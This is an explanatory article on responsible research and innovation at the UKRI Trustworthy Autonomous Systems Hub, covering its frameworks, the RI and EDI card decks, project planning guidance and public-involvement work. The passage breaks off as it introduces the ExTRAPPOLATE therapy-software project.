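# Responsible research and innovation at the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub

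## What the hub meant by responsible research, and who led the work

The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub was a British research centre run jointly by the University of Southampton, the University of Nottingham and King's College London from September 2020. It studied autonomous systems, meaning machines and programs that act with some independence from human control, such as driverless cars, care robots and software that sorts online content. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, paid for it, and Sarvapali Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence at Southampton, led it. The hub asked its researchers to think about how their work might affect people outside the laboratory, and to give some of those people a say in it. In British and European research policy, this is called responsible research and innovation (RRI).

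According to King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* (2022), the hub received £11.7 million of a £33 million programme, including £4 million for pump-priming projects, which are small, short grants to start new work. Much of the rest went to research nodes, university teams that each studied one theme at a cost of about £3 million. The hub's job was to coordinate the nodes and to act as the programme's "shop window", in the words of Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*. The original plan had seven nodes, but by February 2021 UKRI (2021) listed six themes: trust, security, governance and regulation, resilience, functionality, and verification. That month it also opened a call for projects on responsibility, worth £3 million. This is about the cost of one node, so these grants may have replaced the seventh.

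Funding lasted about four years. King's College London received £2,167,330 for its share of the work, which ran from 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2024, according to its record of the *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* grant. Lancaster University's *TAS-S* record shows that the security node ran from November 2020 to the end of October 2024. Southampton held the lead grant, which probably closed at about the same time.

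### Definitions

Horizon Digital Economy Research's *TAS RRI* gives the hub's own definition of RRI as research in which researchers think ahead about its effects on people and the environment, so that it does as much good as possible and avoids harm. This definition draws on two academic definitions and one funder's framework, which differ in an important way.

René von Schomberg, an official at the European Commission, started from the problem that nobody is accountable for whether an innovation is worth having. Before a company can sell a new product, the state makes it show that the product works, is well made and is safe, so someone is accountable for the risks. But governments leave the question of whether the product is worth having to the market, and they defend their research budgets with forecasts of jobs and growth. In *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation*, von Schomberg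 (2013) conceded that RRI had no agreed definition at the time. He defined it as a "transparent, interactive process" in which innovators and the rest of society respond to one another, with a view to whether an innovation is ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. He took the standard of desirability from the Treaty on the European Union, with its commitments to social justice, equality, environmental protection and a competitive economy, arguing that Europeans had agreed to these democratically.

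Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, also writing in 2013, defined responsible innovation as looking after the future through "collective stewardship of science and innovation in the present". They gave it four dimensions: anticipation (thinking ahead about consequences), reflexivity (examining one's own motives and assumptions), inclusion (bringing other people into the discussion) and responsiveness (changing course as a result). These dimensions describe how to conduct research but not what a good result would be, which von Schomberg tried to define using treaty commitments.

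In *Implementing responsible innovation*, Stahl, Portillo and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked on RRI for the hub, treated the two definitions as compatible and judged that the harder problems lay in putting them into practice. They preferred the shorter term "responsible innovation" for the same subject, to show that they followed Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten. Treating the definitions as compatible is sensible for people who have to run workshops and write guidance, but it doesn't settle who decides what is desirable when the people consulted disagree.

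The version of responsible innovation that British engineers meet most often comes from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that managed the TAS programme. EPSRC worked with Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe to produce the AREA framework, short for anticipate, reflect, engage and act, which renamed inclusion "engage" and responsiveness "act". EPSRC tells researchers to explore possible impacts without trying to predict them. It does not prescribe a method, and it accepts that in some cases detailed consideration may be "premature or even unwarranted".

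AREA applies to any science EPSRC funds, from chemistry to robotics. The version the hub used, AREA-Plus, came out of a study of computing. Between 2011 and 2013 a team from Oxford and De Montfort universities interviewed computer scientists, doctoral students, research-council managers and representatives of professional bodies about where their responsibilities ended. Jirotka, Grimpe, Stahl and colleagues (2017), in *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age*, reported what worried them:

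- Nobody can tell what use others will make of a piece of software.
- A program can spread around the world on the day of its release, with little oversight.
- So many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say who should answer for it.
- Technologies merge until it is unclear what any one of them is for.

The team matched these worries, in the order listed, to the "4 Ps" of product, process, people and purpose. Combining the 4 Ps with the four AREA activities gives a grid of 16 cells, each with its own questions. The table shows one cell from each row of the grid in ORBIT's *Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT*, part of a web resource that grew out of the same work.

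| Activity | What EPSRC wants researchers to do | Sample question from the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Explore possible effects, intended or not | Purpose: "Why should this research be undertaken?" |
| Reflect | Examine motives, assumptions and areas of ignorance | People: "Who will take responsibility if things go wrong?" |
| Engage | Open these matters to wider debate | Product: "What are viewpoints of a wide group of stakeholders?" |
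| Act | Use the answers to steer the research | Process: "How can your research structure become flexible?" |

Here, "stakeholder" means anyone who uses, funds, works with or is affected by a piece of research. The Nottingham researchers later turned the grid into a deck of cards.

Some of the computer scientists in the interviews objected to the first row. They said that the uncertainties in their field were social and that it might be improper for a researcher to guess at them. They had a point, because new uses of a technology can be hard to foresee. Von Schomberg describes how surgeons adopted Kinect, a motion sensor that Microsoft had made for video games, for keyhole operations, a use the company had not foreseen. Unwelcome uses can be just as hard to predict. Jirotka and colleagues replied that computer scientists already present visions of the future in their promises and hype, mostly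 without noticing. On this view, anticipation means examining the forecasts that a project already contains, which is a more modest and achievable aim than foresight. Jirotka and colleagues also warned that people can misuse stakeholder engagement for their own ends and that no grid will eliminate conflicts of interest.

### Ethics, integrity and the responsibility of machines

Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a later UKRI programme that took over several of the hub's people and tools, distinguishes RRI from research ethics and research integrity in its *RRI Toolkit*. The toolkit describes research ethics as dealing mainly with the safety of people who take part in a study or whose data it uses, and research integrity as dealing with standards and best practice in the conduct of research. RRI overlaps with both and also covers the long-term effects of the work and its value to society.

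Research ethics overlaps with RRI more than this suggests. Alfred (2025), in *An Introduction to Responsible Research & Innovation*, a training webinar for research staff, defined research ethics as covering work that involves or affects humans, animals and the environment, which would include many people who never signed a consent form. The AREA-Plus grid also lists ethical approval and informed consent in one of its cells. Ethics review seems best understood as one component of RRI, and a narrow one in practice, since a committee usually concentrates on what will happen to people during the study. UKRI's *Responsible innovation* guidance similarly states that responsible innovation "goes beyond consideration of ethics, public engagement, risk and regulation".

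The word "responsibility" also causes confusion in this field because it can refer to who should answer for what an autonomous system does. If a driverless car hits a cyclist, for example, that could be the manufacturer, the owner or the person in the driving seat. The TAS programme funded research on this question under its own heading. The 2021 call offered up to four grants of £400,000 to £700,000, each to run for 30 months from January 2022. UKRI wanted methods for tracing responsibility for a system's decisions and failures, and it distinguished among moral responsibility, legal liability, causal responsibility and the responsibility that goes with a role. It ruled out proposals for "more general responsible research and innovation approaches". Under one of the primary criteria, reviewers looked for evidence that applicants could tell research on responsible systems from the broader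 RRI agenda.

*Philosophy professor awarded EPSRC UKRI grant* announced one of the winning projects, a University of Edinburgh study of "responsibility gaps". These are cases in which an autonomous system does harm and no person seems properly answerable. The four funded teams met in Edinburgh in July 2023 and issued a joint statement, RAi UK's *Edinburgh declaration on responsibility for responsible AI*. These projects belonged to the same programme as the hub's RRI work, and searches for one often return the other.

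An invented case shows how the categories differ. Suppose a team writes software that lets a group of small drones search a collapsed building without a pilot for each. The volunteers who play survivors sign consent forms, the team stores the footage securely, and the ethics committee has every reason to approve. The team also meets the standards of research integrity by reporting its failure rates honestly. A colleague working on machine responsibility adds a log of which operator authorised which flight, so that investigators can trace the cause of a crash. All of this is good practice, but none of it deals with the possibility that a buyer will use the software to hunt people who took no part in the study and whose interests no committee weighed.

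The team ought to raise that possibility as part of RRI. The grid includes questions about unintended uses and "misuse cases", about who benefits and who is in control. The team would then talk to people who know about the issue, such as rescue services and arms-control specialists, and might change its partners, its licence terms or the research itself.

UNA-UK (2022), which campaigned against autonomous weapons, complained of a "complacent and permissive research environment" in publicly funded institutions that study sensitive technology for military applications. It saw a credible risk that the results would be used in such weapons. RRI would have raised the issue but not necessarily have prevented that use. EPSRC expects researchers to report concerns to it and to their own institutions, and to let discussion influence the direction of the work, but AREA contains no threshold at which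 a project must stop. Two teams could work through the same 16 cells with equal care and still reach different decisions about signing a defence contract.

### People and projects

Most of the people who did this work for the hub were at Nottingham. Elvira Perez Vallejos, a professor of mental health and digital technologies there, was the hub's director for RRI, according to Durham University's *Meet the Team*. Her post covered the whole hub. She and three colleagues also edited a journal issue on RRI. *Reflections on Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS)* (Perez Vallejos, Dowthwaite and colleagues, 2023) introduced the issue.

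The TAS RRI project of 2022/23 was a smaller project within the hub, with different leaders. Alan Chamberlain, a senior research fellow in Nottingham's Mixed Reality Lab, and Chris Greenhalgh, a professor of computer science, led it, working with the universities of Oxford and Southampton. It aimed to help researchers across the hub and its network with responsible practices, and to study how artists deal with responsibility in their own work. Chamberlain handled most of the artistic side. He explained in *Thinking about Responsible Research and Innovation and Artificial Intelligence in Context* that he concentrated on RRI in creative settings and ran the hub's artist-in-residence scheme with Steve Benford.

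Virginia Portillo, a research fellow at Nottingham, led RRI work within the project and now coordinates RRI for RAi UK. Peter Craigon, Helena Webb and Bernd Stahl, all at Nottingham by 2024, contributed, as did Carolyn Ten Holter of Oxford. Stahl had helped devise AREA-Plus a decade earlier.

A follow-on project, TAS RRI Impact and Legacy, ran in 2023/24 to collect and share what the team had learned. Efpraxia Zamani of Durham University was a co-investigator and led work on an education toolkit, which came out in April 2025, after the hub's funding had ended.

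The hub shares credit for much of this work with the Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute, a Nottingham centre with its own EPSRC funding. The institute ran three successive RRI projects under the name hoRRIzon, and Portillo led RRI work in all three. The last, described in Horizon Digital Economy Research's *hoRRIzon 3.0*, ran from 3 September 2023 to 31 December 2024 as a formal collaboration with the hub's Impact and Legacy project. It drew on both the earlier hoRRIzon projects and the hub's RRI theme, and its outputs include the cards, their final report and the education toolkit.

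Stahl and colleagues interviewed researchers in an EPSRC-funded "hub" about what helps and hinders responsible innovation. That hub began in 2009, eleven years before the TAS Hub, with which it could easily be confused. The date and the authors' other work suggest that it was Horizon, so the findings bear on the TAS Hub only indirectly, through the people and methods that the two centres shared.

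## The cards and planning guidance given to researchers

The Nottingham team began by asking researchers at Horizon what made responsible innovation hard to do. Everyone they interviewed in the project's first year, 2021/22, thought it very important to conduct research responsibly, according to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *hoRRIzon 2.0*. But they wanted more practical help that suited projects often lasting only 12 months. Some teams had tried the Moral-IT cards, an older Nottingham deck on the ethics and law of technology, and valued them but needed a way to fit them into a short project.

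The Nottingham team therefore made a smaller deck, the Responsible Innovation Prompts and Practice Cards, or RI Cards. In *Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) Prompts and Practice Cards*, Portillo, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2023) wrote that existing card tools for researchers took one to two hours or more to use. Some relied on their own fixed scenarios, some covered only one aspect of a project, and some gave no practical directions. AREA-Plus, the 16-cell grid, sets no order for its questions, so a team has to work out where to begin.

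### How the grid became a deck

The team set four requirements:

1. A group should be able to use the deck in 20 to 60 minutes, so it needed few cards.
2. Each card should have one central idea, distinct from the others.
3. Together, the cards should cover a broad range of issues, including ones that researchers might overlook.
4. People should get something practical out of the exercise straight away.

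It is hard to make a deck both small and broad. The team's advisory group, which included people from ethics, law, computer science and social science, asked for a clear rationale for the choice of cards, and the grid provided one. Portillo and colleagues gave each cell a key concept and a short title, copied in the relevant AREA-Plus questions, and then moved, reworded or added questions until they fitted the title. They also made sure the deck covered the six topics in the European Union's RRI policy: engagement, gender, ethics, science education, open access and governance.

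Two cells got two cards each, which brought the total to 18 cards. The team separated social desirability from sustainability, and training from science education, because it worried that people would neglect a topic that shared a card with another.

Each card has questions ("prompts") in the top half and example actions ("practices") in the bottom half. On Cardographer, the Nottingham web platform that hosts the deck, the prompts on the Unintended Consequences card, which belongs to the cell for "reflect" and "product", include "What might happen if it goes wrong?" The practices were the main addition to the AREA-Plus questions. The team offered them as suggestions, hoping that people would then find the exercise useful themselves and not feel they were doing it for somebody else's benefit.

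Five more cards, titled "Can you agree?", help a group set priorities. Their labels include "Quick wins" and "Most important …and we are doing it". The group lays out these five cards and puts each concept card beside the label that fits it best. It then looks at the concept cards beside "Quick wins" and those it considers important but has not dealt with, and decides which suggested actions to take.

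### Criticisms and later versions

The first public version, 2.1, came out in August 2022 with the 18 concept cards and the five "Can you agree?" cards. Users found most of the concepts clear, but some thought "Research Conduct", "Training" and "Open Science" self-evident, "Science Education" irrelevant and "Shaping Policy" too narrow. They also considered the title "Hard to reach" inappropriate. Portillo and colleagues do not record why, but a common objection to the phrase is that it implies people are at fault for not taking part, when researchers may have made it difficult for them. Other users wanted 16 cards to match the grid, larger titles, a blank card for their own concerns and some explanation of the subject.

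Many of these requests shaped version 3.1, which Greenhalgh, Craigon and colleagues (2023) released in June 2023. It has 16 "aspect" cards, one for each cell, and four cards that introduce anticipation, reflection, engagement and action. Training and education now share a card, and another card has questions about stakeholders who are "under-represented, overlooked or excluded". The team also added a blank card, instructions, three exercises and two lists of possible stakeholders. Besides the people a project hopes to help, the lists include someone who has lost a job because of the technology, an arms company, a "tech-savvy criminal" and someone who will be alive in 20 years. Version 3.1.1, from November 2023, changed only one of these lists.

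A user who dismisses a card as self-evident or irrelevant may be right, but may also be the person who most needs it. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *RRI Prompts and Practice Cards* addresses this by telling groups doing the introductory exercise to ask themselves "whose problem is that?" if a card doesn't seem relevant.

The team also dropped "research" from the name. After discussion with the advisory group, it chose "responsible innovation" because the term was less tied to one policy perspective and better reflected the AREA framework.

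The deck only partly meets the target of 20 to 60 minutes. A group in a hurry can do the introductory exercise in 10 minutes, but the exercise for planning a new project needs at least an hour, and the one for setting priorities takes about as long. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *RRI into practice!*, which announced the first version, describes an activity that took about 90 minutes with up to 15 people. The team had criticised older tools for taking one to two hours, but its own deck saves time mainly for groups that want a short introduction.

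### Planning a project in an hour

The planning guidance, which RAi UK now keeps in its RRI toolkit, can be used with or without the cards. RAi UK advises researchers to start while they are writing a funding proposal, because they will have made many important decisions by the time the money arrives. The proposal team sets aside about an hour, ideally with some stakeholders present, and discusses purpose, people, product and process in turn. The discussions take 35 to 55 minutes in total, which leaves some time to write down the main points and start planning.

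The table applies the exercise to an invented project in which a university team has 12 months to build a robot that carries medicines and blood samples between hospital wards.

| Topic and time | Questions, shortened from RAi UK's list | What the invented team might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, 5–10 minutes | Why do this research? Is it controversial? | The team wants to save nurses' time but has not checked who makes the deliveries now. At this hospital it is mostly porters, who may fear for their jobs. |
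| People, 10–15 minutes | Who benefits? Who might suffer harm? Are the right stakeholders involved? | Patients may get medicines sooner. A robot in a corridor could block a wheelchair or trip someone with poor sight, and the team has spoken to neither group. |
| Product, 10–15 minutes | What unintended uses or environmental effects might there be? | The robot's cameras will film everyone it passes. Managers could use the footage to time the staff's breaks. |
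| Process, 10–15 minutes | Are there ethics concerns? When will the team reflect and replan? | A trial on a ward needs ethical approval. The schedule has no time for design changes before the trial. |

The team then turns its conclusions into an RRI action plan, which RAi UK describes as a clear statement of what a project will do about RRI and why. The plan should be concrete and dedicate time and resources to specific activities. A promise to "engage with stakeholders throughout" would fall short, since nobody could tell whether the team had kept it. The robot team might write these three entries:

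1. In months 1 and 2, six porters and four nurses will attend two workshops of two hours each to help decide which deliveries the robot should make. It will change their work, and at this stage the team can still change its tasks. The project will pay them £15 an hour, or £600 in total.
2. In month 3, an engineer will spend three weeks making the robot process its images on board and delete them immediately, so that nobody can use them to monitor staff.
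3. In month 6, eight wheelchair users and people with poor sight will test the robot in a mock corridor, at a cost of £800. If it blocks or startles anyone, the team will spend month 7 changing its speed and stopping distance, and will postpone the ward trial until it has done so.

RAi UK also recommends that at least one member of the team act as an RRI champion, so that the others don't forget it when they get busy. In the robot project, the champion could check that the corridor test has taken place before anyone books the ward trial. A junior researcher might find it hard to insist on a delay. RAi UK acknowledges that there are limits to what a lone researcher can do, and that RRI works best with support from the research group, the university and the funder.

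Horizon introduced a similar "kick-start" activity for teams developing proposals and added more specific prompts on RRI to its internal proposal form. The Nottingham team also taught people to write action plans. At a training session at Northumbria University, early-career engineers used the cards to write a plan of up to 200 words for a fictional funding proposal. First-year computer science students at Nottingham used the cards to prepare the plan required in their PhD proposals.

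### Responsibility statements

An action plan mainly helps a team organise its own work. In 2024, Portillo, Webb and four co-authors proposed a companion document, the "responsibility statement", in which researchers record their commitments, both for their own use and to share with stakeholders or the public. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *EFRESH Output* summarises the proposal. It includes four examples, two for academics and two for general audiences, which approach responsibility in terms of safety, safeguarding, privacy, impact and the 4 Ps.

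For the hospital robot, a privacy statement could be a notice beside the lifts explaining that the robot deletes its images immediately and naming someone to contact with concerns. Making the commitment public would help patients and staff hold the team to it. But Portillo and her co-authors presented the idea as the start of a discussion, and no study seems to have tested whether such statements change what researchers do.

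### Uptake and feedback

The earliest evidence on the cards comes from 12 sessions with version 2.1, averaging 14 people each. One or two researchers who knew the cards well ran most of the sessions. Participants gave feedback during the activities, and the facilitators added observations. Portillo and colleagues reported that the cards had prompted discussion and helped several projects identify priorities, and that many of the computer science students had thought about aspects of their projects they had not considered before.

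*Responsible Innovation Prompt and Practice Cards* (Portillo, 2024) reported much wider use by October 2024. The team had distributed over 300 physical decks in five countries, and people had used the cards at more than 50 workshops, events and conferences. The event figure is hard to interpret because Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Dive into RRI and beyond*, which seems to date from the winter of 2023/24, had already reported more than 50 events when the team had distributed only 150 decks. The later figure may be out of date or a cautious minimum. The deck and event counts don't show how many people went on to use the cards in their own projects.

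By October 2024, 61 people had also completed an anonymous survey, and Portillo reported that all of them had received the cards well. If the 50 events were about as large as the first 12 sessions, around 700 people attended and fewer than one in ten completed the survey. People who thought the exercise was a waste of time had little reason to respond.

All this feedback went to the people who made the cards, but it is still reasonable evidence that people can understand the cards and base a useful conversation on them. The criticisms of version 2.1 are especially credible, because the makers had no incentive to exaggerate them and changed the deck in response. But there was no comparison group, so the feedback can't show how much of the benefit came from the cards. A good facilitator with 16 questions on a sheet of paper might have started the same conversations, and Portillo and colleagues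 acknowledged that using the cards "benefited from facilitation".

In a better test, some teams would use the cards and others the AREA-Plus grid, with the same facilitator and the same amount of time. Assessors who did not know which teams had used the cards would compare the action plans, then return a year later to see what each team had done. Cardographer could supply some of the data, since it can record where people place the cards in online sessions.

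Some claims in Portillo's report go further than this evidence. Portillo credits sessions with the cards with changing the "trajectories" of UKRI-funded projects, but doesn't name the projects or say what they did differently. Portillo also notes that representatives of all the Keystone projects, one group of projects that RAi UK funds, had used the cards to prepare their successful proposals. This doesn't show that the cards improved anyone's chances, because unsuccessful applicants may have used them too.

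According to Portillo, the BBC used the cards to develop its own responsible innovation toolkit, which the deck's open licence allows anyone to do. The BBC was an interested party, because it was an industry partner of the hub and its research and development department had a representative on Horizon's advisory board. Rhianne Jones, who leads research at the BBC on the responsible use of data-driven technology, according to ODI's *Rhianne Jones*, also appears in a promotional film that Portillo and Sayers announced in *Launching the Responsible Innovation Prompts and Practice Cards (RI Cards) video*. Still, writing a toolkit takes more effort than praising one in a survey, so the BBC's staff probably found the material useful. Portillo does not describe what their toolkit contains or how many people use it.

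In a separate review, Horizon Digital Economy Research and the hub used a survey and a workshop to assess their support for RRI as a whole, and the results were less favourable. Some people didn't know what resources were available, while others felt that the resources, and the ideas of responsibility behind them, had little relevance to their work. Horizon thought the hub's wide range of disciplines and methods might partly explain this. The review is a useful check on the feedback from the card sessions, which came only from participants.

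Respondents also wanted training in different formats. EduRRI, the education toolkit that Zamani led, offers two short stories about fictional inventions, with discussion questions, as an alternative to the cards. Doctoral students and researchers in three focus groups found the stories an engaging way to learn about RRI, though this was again a small test of whether people liked the material.

Portillo and colleagues warned that using the cards, or any other tool, does not mean that a team can consider responsible innovation "done". *Responsibility and Regulation* (2024), a paper on trust in medical AI, repeated the warning. The hospital robot team, for example, could sort all 16 cards and write a good plan, but still run out of money in month 5 and cancel the corridor test.

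In October 2024, Portillo reported that an evaluation was under way to examine the cards' strengths and the barriers that people in different sectors had faced. Horizon Digital Economy Research's summary of the project in early 2025 included more praise from users but no final results. Horizon does not list a finished evaluation among the project's outputs, and none seems to have appeared since.

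People have continued to use the cards. University of Glasgow guidance for research projects lists them as a resource, and the University of Edinburgh's *Case Studies in Design Informatics 1* has an hour-long tutorial based on them. Groups of three or four students choose a technology and a setting, such as robots in hospitality, and pick the most important card from each of the four sets. At the end, their tutor asks whether the deck leaves anything out.

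The latest publicly recorded use of the cards seems to be at a workshop that RAi UK held in Manchester in November 2025. Researchers from eight of its projects described how they had practised RRI, and everyone could use a deck during the discussions and take one home. RAi UK's *RRI and EDI into practice* reports that most of the teams had struggled to recruit participants and work with partners. They felt that handling these difficulties took significant work that often went unseen and unrecognised.

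## Equality, diversity and public involvement in the projects

The teams at the 2025 workshop in Manchester described a problem that had existed for years. Researchers in and around the hub had earlier struggled to recruit the people they hoped to help, and patients in one related project had complained that they had less influence than they expected.

British research funders use "equality, diversity and inclusion" (EDI) to mean the fair treatment and representation of different groups. The term can apply to the people who do the research, the people a study recruits or affects, or the people who help decide what to do, and a project can do well on one and badly on another. A team with equal numbers of men and women might test its robot only on undergraduates. A study might recruit people of every age and ethnicity without giving any of them a say in its questions. A patient group might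 improve the design of a study that then recruits only white patients. Something close to this happened in part of the hub's smart-mirror project.

### Arrangements for researchers and events

The hub's formal equality, diversity and inclusion (EDI) arrangements dealt mainly with how researchers and their guests treated one another. The University of Southampton's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub* lists an inclusive environment, "open to a diversity of views", among the hub's aims. The hub's code of conduct included an anti-harassment policy that covered conferences, members' meetings, committee business and social media. People could email an EDI officer or, at events, approach EDI allies, who wore yellow lanyards so that anyone with a complaint could find them.

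TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), the programme for a two-day event in London that March, describes these arrangements. The hub also asked everyone at the event to complete an anonymous survey to help it find gaps in its EDI plans. It probably had about six months of funding left by then, so the answers could help its successor more than its own projects.

Allies in yellow lanyards can help people who are already present, but they have no influence over who wins grants. Connected Everything, an EPSRC-funded network for research on digital manufacturing, tried to address inequality in funding. *Promoting equality, diversity and inclusion in research and funding* reports that 74.1% of EPSRC funding awarded between 2015 and 2021 went to the Russell Group, an association of research-intensive universities. All three universities that ran the TAS Hub belong to this group. In 2016–17, fewer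 than 7% of EPSRC's research grants went to teams led by women. The network planned to publicise its funding calls widely, hold a question session before each one, make reviewing anonymous and choose visibly diverse panels.

### The EDI cards

Connected Everything also supported the EDI cards, a Nottingham deck that is easy to confuse with the RI Cards. Peter Craigon, who worked on both, developed the EDI cards with Debra Fearnshaw, Oliver Fisher and Emma Hadfield-Hudson. According to the University of Nottingham's *Equality, Diversity and Inclusion (EDI) Cards*, they are meant to help people work out how inclusive their work is, whom it includes or excludes, and how EDI is relevant to them. Each card has a picture, a short explanation and some open questions. The 12 categories include legal definitions and "Uncomfortable questions". Two cover digital manufacturing, and users outside that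 field can leave them out.

In the introductory exercise, a group draws one card for an activity or context and one for a form of inclusion or exclusion, and discusses whether the two are connected. It can then add a protected characteristic under British discrimination law, such as age or disability, and a possible remedy. A group discussing evening meetings and disability might realise that the last accessible bus leaves before the meeting ends.

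Early users liked the idea but needed more help. Horizon's *Equality, Diversity and Inclusion cards* records that their feedback showed a need for a guide, example games so that the number of cards would not overwhelm people, and an app. The hub paid for further work to make the existing deck easier to use, with pump-priming money from January 2023 to March 2024. During 2023 the firm Research Consulting wrote 11 guide cards, and the deck now has a version for mobile phones.

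The published evidence on the EDI cards is mostly praise from people who ran sessions with them. In the University of Nottingham's *Equality, Diversity and Inclusion cards*, Lou Silver, an EDI manager at the Health Research Authority, describes using them in training on managing people. She was pleased that attendees saw the importance of considering these issues well in advance. That is a good result for a training session, but nobody seems to have checked whether projects that used the cards recruited different people afterwards.

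### Who takes part, and whom designers imagine

Helen Smith, Arianna Manzini and Jonathan Ives discussed EDI while designing their research and made recruitment more inclusive as a result. They also continued to plan ways to make their other research activities more accessible. The University of Bristol's *Dr Helen Smith, Dr Arianna Manzini and Professor Jonathan Ives Publication* (2022) summarises their article on the subject.

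The most concrete change Smith and her co-authors made was to let people describe their own gender and ethnicity on a form. Many questionnaires offer a fixed list, and anyone who fits none of the options has to tick "other". Perez Vallejos and colleagues considered self-description more inclusive and less alienating.

Smith, Manzini and Ives counted attention to equality, diversity and inclusion (EDI) as responsible research and innovation because they thought research on new technology should represent the people it will affect. They argued that neglecting EDI can harm both potential participants and the research itself. For example, someone who feels unwelcome may drop out, and the project then loses that person's view of the technology. They did not think one approach would suit every project.

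The new form costs almost nothing, but someone has to sort the written answers before comparing them with, say, census figures. The questionnaire only reaches people who have already heard of the study and shown some interest, so it is more useful for keeping participants than for recruiting them. The work probably came out of the programme's functionality node, where Manzini and Ives ran the University of Bristol's *ARET*, a study of trust in machines whose functions change over time.

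Many of the people a system affects never take part in a study, so it also matters whom the designers have in mind. Efpraxia Zamani, who later led the education toolkit, was a co-investigator on a hub-funded project about inequality at sea, which examined how gender, ethnicity, disability and other aspects of identity combine to disadvantage people. In *Equality and Autonomous Systems*, a Living With AI Podcast episode recorded in May 2023, she described designers who had followed their industry's guidelines on neurodiversity but still assumed that the operator would be able-bodied, and probably white and male. She said the same system might no longer be trustworthy with a different operator. Her team used a board game in its workshops so that people who had faced discrimination could discuss it without further risking their position in the industry.

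### Involvement before there is a design

Public involvement means that people outside the research team help to shape the research. Health researchers usually call it patient and public involvement, or PPI. It does not include participants who only answer a researcher's questions or audiences who only hear about the results.

The hub's podcast, Living with AI, could teach listeners a good deal but gave them no say in the projects. Its host, Sean Riley, interviewed experts on subjects such as driverless cars, drones and Covid-19 tracing. All four guests on the equality episode were researchers. One of them, Lauren White of the University of Sheffield, said she was there to put across the voice of nine disabled young people who had worked on her project.

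Researchers and funders make many of the most important decisions before the public can join in. In its *Equality Impact Assessment* (2021) for the responsibility call, UKRI had to state whom it had consulted. It reported developing the wider TAS programme after an open meeting in October 2019, which publicised the funding and helped researchers find collaborators. UKRI mentioned academics, leading figures in AI and people from other disciplines, but did not say whether any patients, passengers or care workers attended.

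Project teams have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Perez Vallejos and colleagues pointed out that it is difficult to involve people before a grant is awarded without existing funds. A university that asks a carer to spend an afternoon on a proposal has to pay the carer itself, and most proposals fail.

Stevienna de Saille, a sociologist at Sheffield, used a hub pump-priming grant to consult people before there was a particular robot to show them. In *Using LEGO® SERIOUS® Play with stakeholders for RRI*, de Saille, Greenwood and colleagues (2022) noted that few of the many care robots researchers had tried out over the previous decade had reached the market, and blamed user testing that came too late to shape the design.

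The workshops involved 85 people in 15 groups. Forty were members of the public, 11 used care services, and the other 34 were professionals and academics, including social workers, carers, care commissioners and roboticists. Because of the pandemic, the team posted a kit of 56 bricks to each person and ran the sessions on Zoom.

After some practice, each participant built a model of a robot giving care to someone and told its story. They then changed the model to tell the opposite story, so if the person had felt comfortable with the robot, the new model showed what might make them uncomfortable. Finally, participants built small models of the things they would insist on before accepting a robot's care themselves, and the group ranked these by importance.

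One social worker imagined a robot that helped people get out of bed and go to the toilet when they wanted to, without waiting for a care worker. Members of the public disagreed about whether robots should do such intimate tasks. Some valued human touch, while others thought a machine would be more dignified. Carers and social workers often pictured the user as a young disabled person who was otherwise independent, and a robot designed for frail older people may not interest someone like that.

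These were early findings, and there was no robot to apply them to. De Saille and colleagues had chosen to work outside the hub's technical research because, in their experience, engineering projects tend to keep RRI specialists apart from the development work. This meant people could define "robot" and "care" for themselves, but no engineer had to use their answers. The 85 people were also more participants than partners, since the researchers set the tasks and analysed the transcripts. An earlier article by de Saille (2022), on workshops with disabled people, suggested a partial answer to the budget problem, since the results can inform the next proposal if engineers take part.

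White's project, which the hub also funded, involved people sooner. Greenacre, a special school, helped to write the bid, and nine of its students became co-researchers. White said the students took part in every stage, including choosing methods and sharing results. They also changed the subject of the research. The academics had asked whether people trust technology, but the students talked about whether anyone trusted them to have a say in it, and about wanting to meet the designers. On field trips, some of the technology failed to pick up their voices. This is White's own account, given on the hub's podcast, and the school's staff may have contributed more to the bid than the students did.

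Jess+, a musical robot, was also intended to benefit disabled people. Craig Vear, a professor of music and computer science at Nottingham, presented it at the 2024 showcase as a highlight of the TAS programme. The TAS Hub described it there as "breaking down barriers for people with disabilities". The hub's one-line description does not mention any role disabled people had in the robot's design, how many took part or which part of the programme paid for it.

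### Finding people to involve

In TAS for Health at Home, another hub project, researchers studied a "smart mirror" that would monitor symptoms and support treatment. They wanted to set up their own advisory groups of people with multiple sclerosis (MS) and people who had had a stroke. *Reflections on RRI in "TAS for Health at Home"* (Jäger, Dowthwaite and colleagues, 2022) reported that the researchers could not find enough people who could commit to regular meetings, partly because the meetings had to be online. They turned instead to an MS involvement group that already worked with one of the universities, and to a support group for younger adults who had had a stroke.

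Using existing groups saved time, but several members worked full-time, and some were already helping with many other research projects and might have been tired of them.

*Examining the Use of Autonomous Systems for Home Health Support* (Dowthwaite, Reyes Cruz and colleagues, 2023) describes two online meetings with the groups, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Even these short meetings changed the study. The MS group suggested asking about the monitoring of walking, talking and posture, so the team added these topics to its discussion plan and a section on posture to its scenarios. Both groups warned about upsetting material and the strain of online meetings. The team lengthened the sessions to allow for breaks, split one in two, and had a researcher watch the chat for signs of distress.

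The team then held focus groups with 15 people who had had a stroke and six people with MS, most of them from the groups it had already approached. The six with MS were three men and three women, all white, and at least four had degrees. The advisers had made the sessions easier to take part in, but the sample was still too small to be representative. The advisers also had more influence over the study than over the mirror, which already existed and which the researchers used mainly to start discussion.

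### Who decides what to change

The best record of a dispute over influence comes from ExTRAPPOLATE, a project outside the TAS programme. EPSRC funded it through the Human Data Interaction network, but its paper appeared in the hub's special issue on RRI. The researchers, most of them in Nottingham, were developing AutoCICS, software that would analyse transcripts of therapy sessions and advise therapists on how to improve.

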